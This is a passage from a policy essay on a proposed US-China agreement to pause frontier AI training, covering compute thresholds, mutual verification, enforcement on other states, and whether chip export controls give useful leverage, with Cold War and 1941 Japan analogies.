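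One argument against a lone American pause is that it would buy only an estimated six months or so before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement limited to the United States and China might last a couple of years before another developer reached the frontier. To sustain restraint, the two countries would therefore have to bring in or restrain everyone else, so they are something like a k-group only for starting it.

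The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Even the upper limit is a hundredth of the common legal threshold for frontier training, and at least two open models released in 2025 had already exceeded it. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. At the working speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms.

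An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each country could use its own means to check on the other. This deals with the commitment problem much better than enforcement by one country, because neither could exempt itself without the other finding out and leaving. Scher and colleagues also propose phasing in the limits. A country that caught the other cheating early would then have lost one stage of progress rather than the whole race, although a breach near the end could still be decisive.

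The plan gives up the American lead, which makes it acceptable to China but unattractive to Washington. Bessent says the United States must keep that lead. The proposal openly acknowledges the loss and concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Since it was written, the two governments have opened a dialogue, but the American position on the lead has hardly moved.

Other states would then face two powerful enforcers instead of one. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join once they understand the danger, with security guarantees and access to permitted AI for members and sanctions for states that refuse. The superpowers' joint enforcement of nuclear non-proliferation suggests that such pressure could work, at least on states that depend on one of them. But India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it regards the exemption for five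 nuclear states as discriminatory. A two-member council that relaxed the rules for its own laboratories would face the same complaint. Applying the same limits to every state, including the two leaders, would address much of that complaint.

### Does leverage help to get a deal?

Supporters of chip controls argue that China will agree to stop only if the alternative is a race it expects to lose. If the United States gave China equal access to chips first, China would have less reason to negotiate, and Washington would have given away the best thing it had to offer. The main controls date from October 2022, so the diplomatic damage is largely done, and lifting them now would not undo all of it.

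Critics reply that the United States has plenty of leverage but China trusts it very little. No administration imposed the controls to obtain a mutual pause, so China sees them as an attempt to hold it back. On this view, each new restriction makes a deal less likely, while easing some would restore at least some trust.

Both arguments fit the two-period example. Sanctions that cost China 3 lower the value of p it requires to comply from 0.5 to 0.2. If its trust stays at p = 0.4, China complies where it would otherwise have refused. But suppose p started at 0.6 and the sanctions convinced China that the United States wanted supremacy, so that p fell to 0.1. China would have complied without the sanctions and now refuses. The dispute continues partly because nobody can measure p.

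States under pressure from a rival have sometimes accepted limits and sometimes gone to war. In 1979 NATO decided to place new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, while offering to limit them if the Soviet Union limited its own. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived in 1983, but it later returned, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their missiles of that kind. A change of Soviet leader helped a great deal. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil to stop its expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders thought that accepting the American terms would end their country's position as a great power, and they chose war while they still had fuel.

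NATO had told the Soviet Union from the start what it could do to limit the missiles, and the terms bound both sides. Japan also knew what the United States wanted, but its leaders were unwilling to concede that much. Leverage seems to help when the target can meet the terms without becoming vulnerable to the other side. The chip controls could meet that condition if the United States offered to relax them in return for limits that American laboratories would also obey. It has not publicly made such an offer, and China has little reason to expect one while American officials describe their country's lead as the goal.
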